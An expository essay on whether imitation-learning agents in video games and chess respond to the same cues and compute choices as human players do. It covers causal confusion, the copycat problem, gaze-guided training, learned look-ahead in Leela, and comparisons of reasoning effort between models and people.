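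A game-playing agent's limits and advantages can both be mistaken for differences in judgment. A clone with no sound input doesn't react to footsteps, but it might if it could hear them. If an agent wins by reacting in 70 milliseconds, its wins aren't evidence that it has better judgment than the people it beats. For a fair comparison with an agent that plays from small, silent pictures, we could ask people to play on a small, silent screen.

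It isn't always clear which limits to equalize, though, because some of them shape how people decide. If a game gave people more time to respond, for example, they might anticipate attacks less. An agent that behaved like them under those conditions would be little evidence about ordinary play. To study how people normally decide, it makes more sense to give the agent human limits than to change the limits people play under.

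An agent with the same information as a person may still use it differently. The most accurate networks that Linsley and colleagues tested saw the same kind of photographs as people, but relied more on background textures than people did. Similarly, a shooting-game agent with excellent hearing could ignore footsteps and turn around at a particular time, if attacks in its training data usually came at about that time.

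## Whether the agent responds to the same cues as a person

Players in a shooting game may turn round because they hear footsteps. If attacks usually come at the same times, an agent trained to imitate those players can learn to turn at those times instead, and its behavior will match theirs for as long as the timing holds. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that an agent can make this kind of mistake even when the right cue is available to it, and that giving it more information can make the mistake more likely.

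### Braking for the brake light

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a self-driving system that learns from recordings of a human driver. The camera sees the road and also the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes for pedestrians and other obstacles, but the system can match the recordings nearly as well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after it has braked. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the same system learns to brake for pedestrians.

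The wrong cue can predict a driver's braking well. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains 20 obstacles that last ten frames each. The driver brakes in exactly those frames, and a light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before.

| | Frames | Obstacle present | Light on | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame of an obstacle | 20 | yes | no | yes |
| Later frames of an obstacle | 180 | yes | yes | yes |
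| First frame after an obstacle | 20 | no | yes | no |
| All other frames | 780 | no | no | no |

A policy that brakes for obstacles matches the driver in all 1,000 frames, and one that brakes for the light matches in 960. Engineers usually test a clone on recordings held back from training, but the light is also on during braking in those recordings, so the second policy would again score about 96%. When the second policy drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so it never brakes and hits all 20 obstacles.

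A driver's slow reactions can make the wrong cue predict braking better than the right one. At 20 frames a second, a driver who takes a fifth of a second to react brakes four frames after an obstacle appears and releases the brake four frames after it has gone. A policy that brakes whenever an obstacle is present is therefore wrong in eight frames per obstacle and matches the driver only 84% of the time. A policy that brakes for the light is still wrong in only two frames per obstacle and matches the driver 96% of the time. To do better, a policy would have to remember what was on the road four frames earlier.

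De Haan and colleagues gave policies a record of the demonstrator's previous action to produce the error on purpose. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, this record was a small number printed in a corner of the screen. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people. With or without the record, the policies almost perfectly predicted actions held back from training. But the policies with the record needed many more demonstrations to play as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the demonstrator's actions better.

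The same thing happened without a planted cue when Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4).

Statistics on the recordings may not pick out the right cue either. In MountainCar, a simulation of a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, the planted cue shared 0.65 bits of information with the demonstrator's next action, while one of the two real causes shared only 0.38 bits. The usual next step is to measure how much each feature adds to what the previous state and action already tell us about the next action. By that measure, the planted cue and both real causes fell below 0.03 bits, because the present state follows almost entirely from the previous one.

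De Haan and colleagues therefore had to experiment. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, and they trained a single network that can act on any of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G])$$

$X$ is the list of features, and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that switches each feature on or off. The search for the right $G$ used one of two methods. The first was to let the policy act and add up its rewards. The second was to ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the candidate sets disagreed. In MountainCar and with a simulated one-legged robot, the first method found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

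The method requires separate features, so for the Atari games a second network first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. Choosing cues by reward finds the ones that lead to good play, which may not be the ones a particular person uses. Only questioning the demonstrator addresses this mismatch, and it didn't help in the Atari games.

### Copying the last action

An agent can work out the previous action even when it isn't shown on the screen. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action would match the driver at every moment except the one when the driver pulls away, but if it controlled the car, it would stay at the light forever.

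They call this the copycat problem, and expect it when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can recover the last action from what it observes. A policy can often learn to infer past actions from a few recent frames, much as an inverse dynamics model does. Leaving past actions out of the input may therefore not prevent the problem, which is why Durst and colleagues also left past positions out of MLMove's input.

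Wen and colleagues looked for copying by training a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. On six simulated robots, the predictions were more accurate for the clones than for the demonstrators, which were again programs. For the one-legged robot, the average squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. More predictable clones also tended to earn less reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move. Ordinary logs can therefore reveal this error if someone checks the order of the actions as well as their totals.

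Their remedy trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the next action, and penalizes the policy when that network succeeds. The policy therefore tends to keep information about the previous action only if it helps predict the next one. With a further penalty for passing on surplus information, the one-legged robot's average reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780. With the second network alone, the reward was 683, even though the policy's error in predicting the demonstrator's actions was about ten times the plain clone's. When the policies worked from images, the improvement wasn't significant.

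Copying past commands is still a problem. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests, using about 5.5 million frames from a planning program. Its typical error on held-back frames was 0.02 meters per second, but it failed all 60 test flights. Replacing the drone's last command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by 0.85 meters per second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. Without the last command, the policy relied on the drone's measured speed in the same way.

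### Open Pixels2Play

A larger model trained on more data might not need such remedies. To test this, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 8,300 hours of experienced players in over 40 games for *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. Their policy, Open Pixels2Play, receives frames of 192 by 192 pixels, its own past actions and sometimes a written instruction, and chooses keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. They trained versions with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames.

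They began with a toy version of the braking problem. A small network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous frame, and three features of pure noise. The training data contain only perfect driving. To see which cue the network has learned, they compare two situations in which the cues disagree:

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

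A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.01 in the second scores 4.5. One that follows the light, braking with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9, scores −2.9. A perfect policy would have an infinite score. Networks with more layers reached a good score sooner. A network that could only add up weighted features made no progress, even though it could represent the right rule.

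Nobody can list the right cues for a whole video game, so for the full models they measured something narrower, how much the predicted action depends on the video rather than on past actions. They took recorded sequences and replaced some frames at random with frames from another scene in the same game, leaving the past actions alone. The causality score adds up how much the model's predictions change:

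$$\text{score} = \sum_{b,\,c} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{b,c} \,\|\, \tilde{p}_{b,c}\big)$$

Here $b$ runs over the recorded sequences and $c$ over the equal parts of each sequence. At the end of each part, $p_{b,c}$ is the model's set of action probabilities with the original frames, and $\tilde{p}_{b,c}$ is the set after the swap. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the swap lowers the probability of pressing a key from 0.9 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If the probability only falls to 0.89, the divergence is about 0.0005, and the model barely uses the picture.

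The score generally rose with the size of the model and the amount of data, except with the smallest set of 30 million frames. It also kept rising during training after the model had begun to overfit, meaning its predictions on new recordings were getting worse. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than one of the same size trained on 500 million. Memorization may explain this, since a network that has memorized which action goes with which frame also depends heavily on the picture.

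### Past actions make play look more human

Yue and colleagues gave Open Pixels2Play its own past actions as input, despite the copycat problem, because the play looked more human. On the project's website, they explain that without past actions the model keeps issuing new actions, whereas people hold a direction for several seconds or pause before acting. With past actions, the model also held keys and then switched. But it could also copy those past actions, and copying was pronounced when they had little data or left out the small network that turns the model's output into separate key and mouse actions.

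An invented case shows how both can be true. Suppose players hold the forward key 90% of the time, in stretches that average three seconds, or 60 frames. A policy that presses the key with probability 0.9 in every frame, whatever it did before, gets the total right. But its stretches average only ten frames, so the character stutters. A policy that knows whether the key was down can get both right. It releases a held key with probability 1/60 in each frame and presses a released key with probability 0.15, which gives

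$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 1/60} = 90\%$$

of the time with the key down, in stretches that average 60 frames. This policy never uses the picture. It matches two human statistics where the stuttering one matches only the first, and it would run into a wall and keep running.

Relying on past actions is somewhat like what people do. A player running toward a door keeps running because they still want to get there. The recording doesn't contain that intention, but the previous action is a fair substitute for it. However, the player stops on reaching the door or seeing an enemy, while an agent that copies its previous action stops more or less at random.

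In an outside test, *Cortex* ran the smallest released version of Open Pixels2Play on the first level of Quake. The model finished none of its five two-minute attempts and once stood still for 34.5 seconds. The Cortex policy, which doesn't take past actions as input, also never finished the level, but it never stood still for more than 3.9 seconds in 40 attempts. Copying its own past actions would make a model pause for a long time, but this comparison doesn't show that copying was the cause, because the Cortex policy was trained only on Quake and differs in many other ways.

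The evidence that past actions make play look more human is also thin, since it consists of demonstration videos and the researchers' own description of them. The researchers compared the four model sizes more formally and rated the largest best. They judged the videos themselves, without knowing which model had produced each one, and used the best of three runs for each task. Their judgment combined resemblance to a human player with progress through the game, so a more skillful model could win without being more human-like.

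### Which part of the picture?

A high causality score shows that a model's choices depend on the video, but it doesn't show which part of the video matters, because swapping a whole frame changes the enemies, walls, ammunition counter and lighting at once. A policy that fled from every red object would score well, and so would one that recognized each room and repeated what players usually did there.

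Yue and colleagues accidentally found that their model responded to a difference people could not see. Their training and playing software shrank the frames with slightly different methods, which contributed to the model playing poorly even though it made good predictions on recordings. Video compression had a similar effect. The team made the two methods match exactly and randomly altered colors, blur and noise during training, which greatly reduced the model's sensitivity to such details.

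The model failed differently in a Quake maze where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. According to the website, it pressed all three in only about 20% of attempts, but in about 80% when instructed to press the red button. The recorded players often pressed a button while turning round, so the press was a tiny part of what they did, even though it was why they had gone there. A policy can therefore copy their route closely without pressing the buttons.

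Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, argue that this is a general weakness of demonstrations, which show what a person does but not why. If a coffee cup always stands next to a bowl in the demonstrations, a robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl instead of for the cup. So they had people attach markers to the objects that mattered and explain in words what they were doing. Robots trained this way did better than robots trained with several other methods, especially in new situations. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily put every visual cue into words.

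### Training agents on human gaze

Eye trackers can record cues that people can't or don't report. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded players' eyes during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games. They turned the gaze points into a map for each frame, with bright patches where the player was looking and fainter ones for where they looked just before and after. Their training adds a second penalty to the usual one for behavior cloning:

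$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \rVert^2$$

In this formula, $g_i$ is the gaze map for frame $o_i$, and $\phi(\psi(o_i))$ is a map showing how active the image-processing part of the network is at each place in the frame. $N$ is the number of frames, $M$ is the number of points in a map, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the gaze penalty. The agent doesn't need gaze data when it plays.

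The gaze penalty raised scores by 13.0% on average over plain cloning. The gain was 27.1% in versions of the games that printed the previous action on the screen, as in de Haan's experiments. The larger gain makes sense because players have no reason to look at that number. But the penalty recovered only part of the lost score. In Demon Attack, the printed number cut the plain clone's score from 734 to 263, and the penalty raised it to 437. In a driving simulator, the penalty improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

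These gains might have come from any training that makes a policy focus on part of the image. *GazeAct* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, tested this by training policies toward four kinds of map: real human gaze, a program's estimate of what stands out, the middle of the image, and a uniform spread. Real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task, so human gaze seems to carry information about which parts of a scene matter.

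Other gaze methods crop or mask the picture around where a person would probably look, or train one network to predict both gaze and action, according to *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026). All of them are limited by what gaze can show. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) points out that people usually look at a single point and take in much from the edges of their vision, which is hard to model. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that irrelevant features don't affect where an expert looks, but admit that experts get distracted. They also say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. A gaze map marks places in the picture, but a policy can still infer its last action from the movement of the objects the player was watching, and repeat it.

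*ActGaze* (2026) alters parts of the image, records how much a trained policy's predicted action changes, and uses the result instead of human gaze to focus the policy's later training. This improved performance on precise handling tasks, but the focus comes from the first policy's own predictions, so any wrong cue it has learned can persist. *ActGaze* treats the changes as estimates of how relevant each part of the image is, not as strong evidence that the part causes the action, because an altered image may be unlike any the policy was trained on.

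### Looking at the same place

Agents can learn to attend to roughly the same things as people without any gaze data. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied agents that had learned six Atari games from the score alone. To see what an agent relied on, they blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's final internal layer changed. They then compared the resulting maps with a model's predictions of where expert players would look.

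The correlation between the agents' maps and human gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards, along with the agents' scores. Training did not reward matching human gaze, so this is better evidence of shared cues than the same correlation would be in an agent trained on gaze. The match is still modest. Maps from agents that differed only in their random starting points correlated with each other at 0.92, far more than with human gaze.

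Some of the gap between agents' attention and human gaze may come from how attention is measured, since an eye tracker misses anything a player keeps in mind without looking at it. When Guo and colleagues made distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, their agents attended to the number of lives left in Breakout. People rarely look at that number, but they may well remember it. This could also help explain why *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) found that agents' attention covered more of the screen than human gaze did. The experts in Guo's comparison could also take their time over each frame, so their gaze may differ from that of someone playing at full speed.

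People also differ from one another, so an agent is fairly judged against that variation. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pools the gaze data of all its players to bring out general differences between people and agents. Pooling suits that purpose, but a pooled gaze map can't show whether an agent falls outside the human range.

Even if their maps matched perfectly, a player and an agent could be responding to different cues, because one place in a picture holds many features. Suppose both rely on the patch of screen that contains an approaching enemy. The player backs away because the enemy is raising a weapon, while the agent backs away because the enemy is red and only red enemies attacked in the training data. Their maps are the same until someone changes the enemy's color. The maps also show how much a patch affects a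 decision but not which action it favors, so an agent that charges at the enemy could have the same map as one that runs.

Gaze and blurring also measure different things. People often look at something, such as an empty doorway, to rule it out, and then carry on as before. They may also look somewhere because they heard a sound. An agent without hearing could learn to concentrate on the same doorway just because players often looked at it, and doing so would reduce its gaze penalty.

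Training an agent on human gaze also makes a match with gaze weaker evidence that it responds to the same cues as a person, just as adding muted rounds to the training data would make the muting test easier to pass. The GABRIL penalty applies to the average strength of the network's activity at each place on the screen, so weak activity in a corner could still decide the action.

### Is scale a general remedy?

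Yue and colleagues suggest that using larger models and more varied data may be one practical solution to causal confusion. The table of braking frames gives a reason this could work. The two rules differ in only 40 of 1,000 frames, so a policy can learn early on to copy and fit most of the recording. After that, it can improve only by learning from the frames where the light and the driver disagree, and a larger model with more data has a better chance of doing so.

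Their measurements are consistent with this. On the curve they fitted for the largest model, increasing the data from 30 million to 500 million frames lowers its average uncertainty about the keyboard only from about 1.15 to 1.13, where 1 is perfect prediction. Players hold keys for many frames at a time, so most predictions are probably easy for any of the models. The moments when a player changes course barely affect the average, but they distinguish an agent that responds to the game from one that repeats its own earlier actions.

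This reasoning works only if the data contains such moments. In the corridor, an enemy who comes near always makes footsteps, so no number of ordinary rounds would favor the bot that listens over the one that reads coordinates. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a similar case, a simulated ant navigating a windy maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. Policies that rely on the compass steer into walls when the wind changes. More recordings in the same wind would make the compass look more trustworthy. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning loses its guarantee when something hidden affects both the action and its result. More data does not restore that guarantee.

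Scale can also make a clone rely more on the picture, but on the wrong part of it. A background that reliably appears with a human choice can help a clone predict that choice, just as background textures helped the classifiers that Linsley and colleagues tested. Using the background would raise the clone's causality score.

More data therefore seems likely to reduce copying when the recordings contain enough moments where the player changes what they are doing, but unlikely to help when cues always occur together. In that case, the kind of data matters more than the amount. Open Pixels2Play's training included a small set of recordings, less than 1% of the total, in which a person took over after the agent had got stuck. These show how people respond to situations caused by the agent's mistakes, which are rare in ordinary play. For the corridor, a few hours of people playing with the sound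 muted would help more than thousands of further hours with it on. The players would miss more of the approaching enemies, so a policy that read the coordinates and ignored the sound would no longer match their play.

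## Whether the agent computes its choices as a person does

Chess removes most of the differences in information that complicate shooting games, because the players and a program that predicts their moves all see the whole board. The program may still differ from the players in whether it calculates ahead or recognizes a familiar pattern. Some programs that imitate chess players calculate ahead and others don't, so researchers can compare how well each kind predicts human moves. They can also examine the networks to find the steps that lead from a position to a move.

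### Predicting moves without calculating

Conventional chess engines such as Stockfish choose a move by search, playing out moves and replies on an internal copy of the board and comparing the results. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from players of similar strength, as measured by Elo rating. Given a position, Maia produces a probability for every move in a single pass through the network, without playing any moves out.

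Maia-2 replaced the separate networks with one that takes the players' ratings as input. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present the newest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. They tested it on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. They left out the opening moves, which people often memorize, and moves by players who were running out of time. The scores below show how often each program's top-ranked move matched the person's.

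| | Matched the human move | Uses earlier moves or positions | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | no | no |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | no | no |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | yes | no |
| Allie | 55.7% | yes | no |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | yes | yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | yes | no |

A score of 57.1% is better than it may look, because players choose different moves in the same position. If 60% choose one move and 40% choose another, a program's expected accuracy in that position is at most 60%, even if it estimates both probabilities exactly.

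Maia-3 receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, and Monroe and colleagues found that this substantially improved its predictions. Earlier positions rarely matter under the rules of chess, but a player's last few moves can reveal a plan. So even in chess, a program given only the current position lacks information that the player has.

The best predictor in the table does no search, although people do calculate in some positions. Perhaps blitz players rely mostly on recognition. The network might also do some calculating within its single pass, or it might have learned, without calculating, which moves people tend to find by calculation.

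### What search adds

Allie, the program in the table that can search, comes from Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained it on 91 million blitz games to predict the next move, how many seconds a person would spend on it, and who would win. It can then search longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer:

$$N = \lfloor c \cdot t(m) \rfloor$$

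Here $m$ is the game so far, $t(m)$ is the predicted thinking time in seconds, and $N$ is the number of continuations that Allie explores. The constant $c$ scales $N$ so that it averages 50. If the average predicted time were five seconds, $c$ would be 10, and a move predicted to take 12 seconds would get 120 continuations.

Search hardly changed how often Allie matched human moves overall, though it improved the match for players rated 2300 and above. It had a much larger effect on playing strength. In Lichess games against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 without search, 2318 with the same amount of search on every move, and 2528 when the amount depended on predicted thinking time. Search removes many of the mistakes that the network makes on its own and that strong players avoid. But an agent as strong as a person can still choose its moves differently.

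Allie's predicted thinking times correlate with real ones at 0.697, which accounts for about half of the variation. Thinking time is usually good evidence about a procedure, as in Sternberg's experiment with lists of digits, but it is much weaker evidence here because Allie was trained to predict it. Without search, Allie does about the same amount of computation whether it predicts one second of thinking or twelve. Some opponents complained that it took a long time in positions with only one reasonable move, where a person who spends time comparing alternatives would have moved at once.

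*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separates prediction from calculation. Maia-3 first proposes the 16 moves a person is most likely to play. Stockfish then searches and scores each one, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Carlson trained two versions on the same data from strong players, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. The scores reduced the average prediction penalty by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. The reduction was largest, at 41%, where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

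Carlson takes this as a sign that the engine supplies the calculation that a network trained on recognition lacks. But today's experts have studied with engines and may just be remembering engine moves, so Carlson repeated the comparison in Go. Search improved predictions for professionals by 2.2% in games from 2025 and by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs were widely available. For amateurs it made almost no difference. We can't tell from the chess results whether calculation matters less to weaker players, because Matilda received no engine scores for blitz games by players rated below 2800.

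Even for the strongest players, the improvement doesn't show that they searched. Stockfish's score indicates whether a move fails. A grandmaster who works out the refutation and one who recognizes the danger at a glance will both reject the move, so the score will help to predict both of their choices. Stockfish also examines far more positions than anyone could in a blitz game. The experiment shows that experts' choices depend on tactical facts that Maia-3 misses, but not how they discover those facts.

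Search can also make a program look more human on one measure and less human on another. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, then added a search of 100 simulated continuations per move. With search, the program matched the players' actual moves 26.3% of the time, down from 45.5%. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also compared the overall mix of moves each player and program made, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Search reduced the average difference from 0.141 to 0.101, while a player's own games, split into two groups, differed by 0.046. They acknowledge that this reduction may simply reflect search spreading the program's choices more evenly.

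### Looking ahead inside a single pass

A network that runs no search program might still compute future moves as information passes through its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines a network with search, but they studied the network alone. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the board's 64 squares, so they could change the values for one square without changing the others.

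Researchers chose about 22,500 chess puzzles that the neural network Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should matter when it chooses the knight move.

To test this, they made a second version of each puzzle with a small change, such as an extra piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the values for one square in one layer from the altered version into the run on the original and measured how far Leela's preference for the right move fell:

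$$\text{effect} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the right move before the swap and $p'$ is the probability after it. In layer 10, swapping the values for the third move's landing square had an average effect of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For most other squares, the average effect was at most 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

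Jenner and colleagues then found a component in a later layer that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When they set the single number controlling that connection to zero, this reduced a probability of 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the third move's landing square from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

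*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh moves too, though the seventh was hard to detect. Leela also seems to evaluate more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another.

This is strong evidence that a network can look ahead without a search program. It is weaker evidence about imitation agents, because Leela learned from the results of earlier searches rather than human games. Leela's training rewards look-ahead wherever search would find a better move, while training on human moves rewards it only where people found such a move or where look-ahead helps predict what they would miss.

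Leela's look-ahead may also differ from a person's. Someone calculating the knight sacrifice would normally consider the pawn capturing the knight before considering the rook move. Cruz's probes could read the opponent's reply from the network, but interfering with that reply had little direct effect on Leela. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter much, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse.

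A network that looks ahead doesn't necessarily choose the move its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the chess network Leela would have played if its computation had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but was later overtaken, usually by a quieter move. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. The look-ahead was still working, but the last layers favored safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. A cautious human player might also see a sacrifice and decide against it, but an observer who had only the final moves couldn't distinguish that player from one who never saw the sacrifice.

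### How Maia plays like a beginner

Maia learns from human games and takes a rating as input, so researchers can study what changes inside it when it imitates a stronger player. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) took an eight-layer version of Maia-3, switched off each of the 128 components that pass information between squares, one at a time, and calculated the average depth of those that mattered to a given move. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, this average depth increased. The largest increase, 0.88 of a layer, was for knight moves that attack the king and queen together.

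Litman notes that this echoes a finding about people, who plan further ahead as they become more expert. But the two may share little more than the word "deeper", because a later layer is a later stage of processing, which needn't involve moves further into the future. Quiet moves and blunders also came to depend on later layers. Checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts, although longer checkmates take more calculation.

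Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, asked why Maia-2 makes beginners' mistakes when its rating input is low. The network might not represent the threats that a beginner overlooks, or it might represent them and still play the beginner's move. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating and plays the best move at a high one. Then they trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a certain piece is under threat, in the network's internal values. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating.

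At low ratings, Maia-2's internal values still contain the information needed for much better play. Jiao and colleagues showed this by retraining only the last layer, which turns those values into moves. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions that the retraining hadn't used. The blunders therefore don't come from a failure to represent the threat. The result doesn't show that the original network computes the best move and then discards it, because the retraining taught the last layer which moves were best in similar positions.

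Human beginners often leave a queen undefended because they haven't noticed the attack. If that is the usual cause, Maia-2 makes the same mistake for a different reason, and resembles the actress in Yudkowsky's example, who can perform another person's errors without being prone to them. But Jiao and colleagues didn't test people, and some beginners notice a threat and then forget it while thinking about their own attack.

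### Human biases in unfamiliar positions

Biases can also reveal how someone chooses, especially when their cause is known. Afek and Neiman's *Invisible Chess Moves* (2012) describes good moves that people tend to overlook. Players prefer advancing to retreating and the center to the edges. They like captures and checks, and follow advice from chess lessons, such as to castle and bring out the major pieces.

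*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) tested Maia for these biases outside its usual positions. Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish, with one of their moves chosen at random whenever they disagreed. This led to positions that Maia might not have reached alone. In 10,000 pairs of conflicting recommendations, Maia recommended more captures, checks and castling moves than Leela did, more moves by knights, bishops and queens, and fewer moves along the edges. It did not recommend fewer backward moves.

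Afek and Neiman attribute the human version of the missing bias to the player's physical viewpoint, since a player sits at one end of the board and looks toward the other. Maia has no such viewpoint, so it could acquire the bias only by copying its effects. However, the test compares Maia with Leela, not with people in the same positions. Maia could appear to favor captures only because Leela avoids them, and it could avoid backward moves as much as people do without the test showing it, if Leela avoids them too. The test also counts how often each network recommends a kind of move, whereas the human bias is a tendency to miss good moves of that kind. So the results make Maia look more human than Leela in most respects, but they don't show that it misses the same good moves that people do.

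### When effort rises and falls together

Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, and they write more on some problems than on others, so their effort can also be compared with people's. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS). They gave people and a reasoning model seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logical inference and puzzles with visual patterns. They timed the people and counted the tokens, or pieces of words, in the model's reasoning. The model wrote more on problems that took people longer. This was true both across kinds of problem and among problems of the same kind.

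Nobody trained the model to reproduce human thinking times, so its match with them is better evidence than Allie's. But almost any method takes longer on a harder problem. A person adding two long numbers and a program adding them digit by digit both slow down as the numbers grow, even if they have little else in common. The match among problems of the same kind is more informative, especially where people find one problem harder for reasons other than its length.

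In *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tracked how a model's preference between answers changed from layer to layer in a single pass. Someone asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before settling on Springfield, and a model may likewise favor the wrong city in its middle layers. Measures of these changes helped predict people's accuracy and reaction times beyond what the model's final output could predict. This suggests that some questions create a similar conflict in people and models, but it doesn't show that both resolve it in the same way.

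Reading provides a clear case where the match breaks down. In the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted. At "ran" they have to start again, and they slow down sharply. One influential theory says that reading time depends on how unexpected a word is:

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

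The probability comes from a language model that has read the sentence up to that word. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) tested the theory on 2,000 people in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*. They used ordinary sentences to work out how much each unit of surprisal slows a reader, and used that rate to predict the slowdown in misleading sentences. The real slowdown was far larger than predicted, and the models also failed to predict which kinds of misleading sentence would slow readers most.

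When people read a sentence, they may do something that the probability of the next word doesn't capture, such as taking the sentence apart and rebuilding it. A model that is better at predicting text isn't necessarily better at predicting how long people take to read it. Oh and Schuler (2023) found in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* that larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. One likely reason is that large models have learned so many names and facts that they assign high probability to words that surprise an ordinary reader.

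### Which human process?

All these comparisons assume that there is a human way of doing the task, but in chess it isn't obvious what that way is. Adriaan de Groot's studies found that masters calculate little more than weaker players. In *Perception in chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from a real game. The master could put back about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters store a great many familiar patterns, which draw their attention to good moves.

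Other evidence suggests that calculation plays a larger part. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of planning to people's moves in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row, and found that better players looked further ahead. Experts may well use stored patterns to find a few moves and calculation to check them. A network that goes straight from a position to a move isn't necessarily unlike a person, since a strong player in a fast game may often do much the same. Stored patterns can also come from earlier reasoning, and it is similarly unclear whether the signaling conventions of the card game Hanabi are stored rules or are reasoned out during play.

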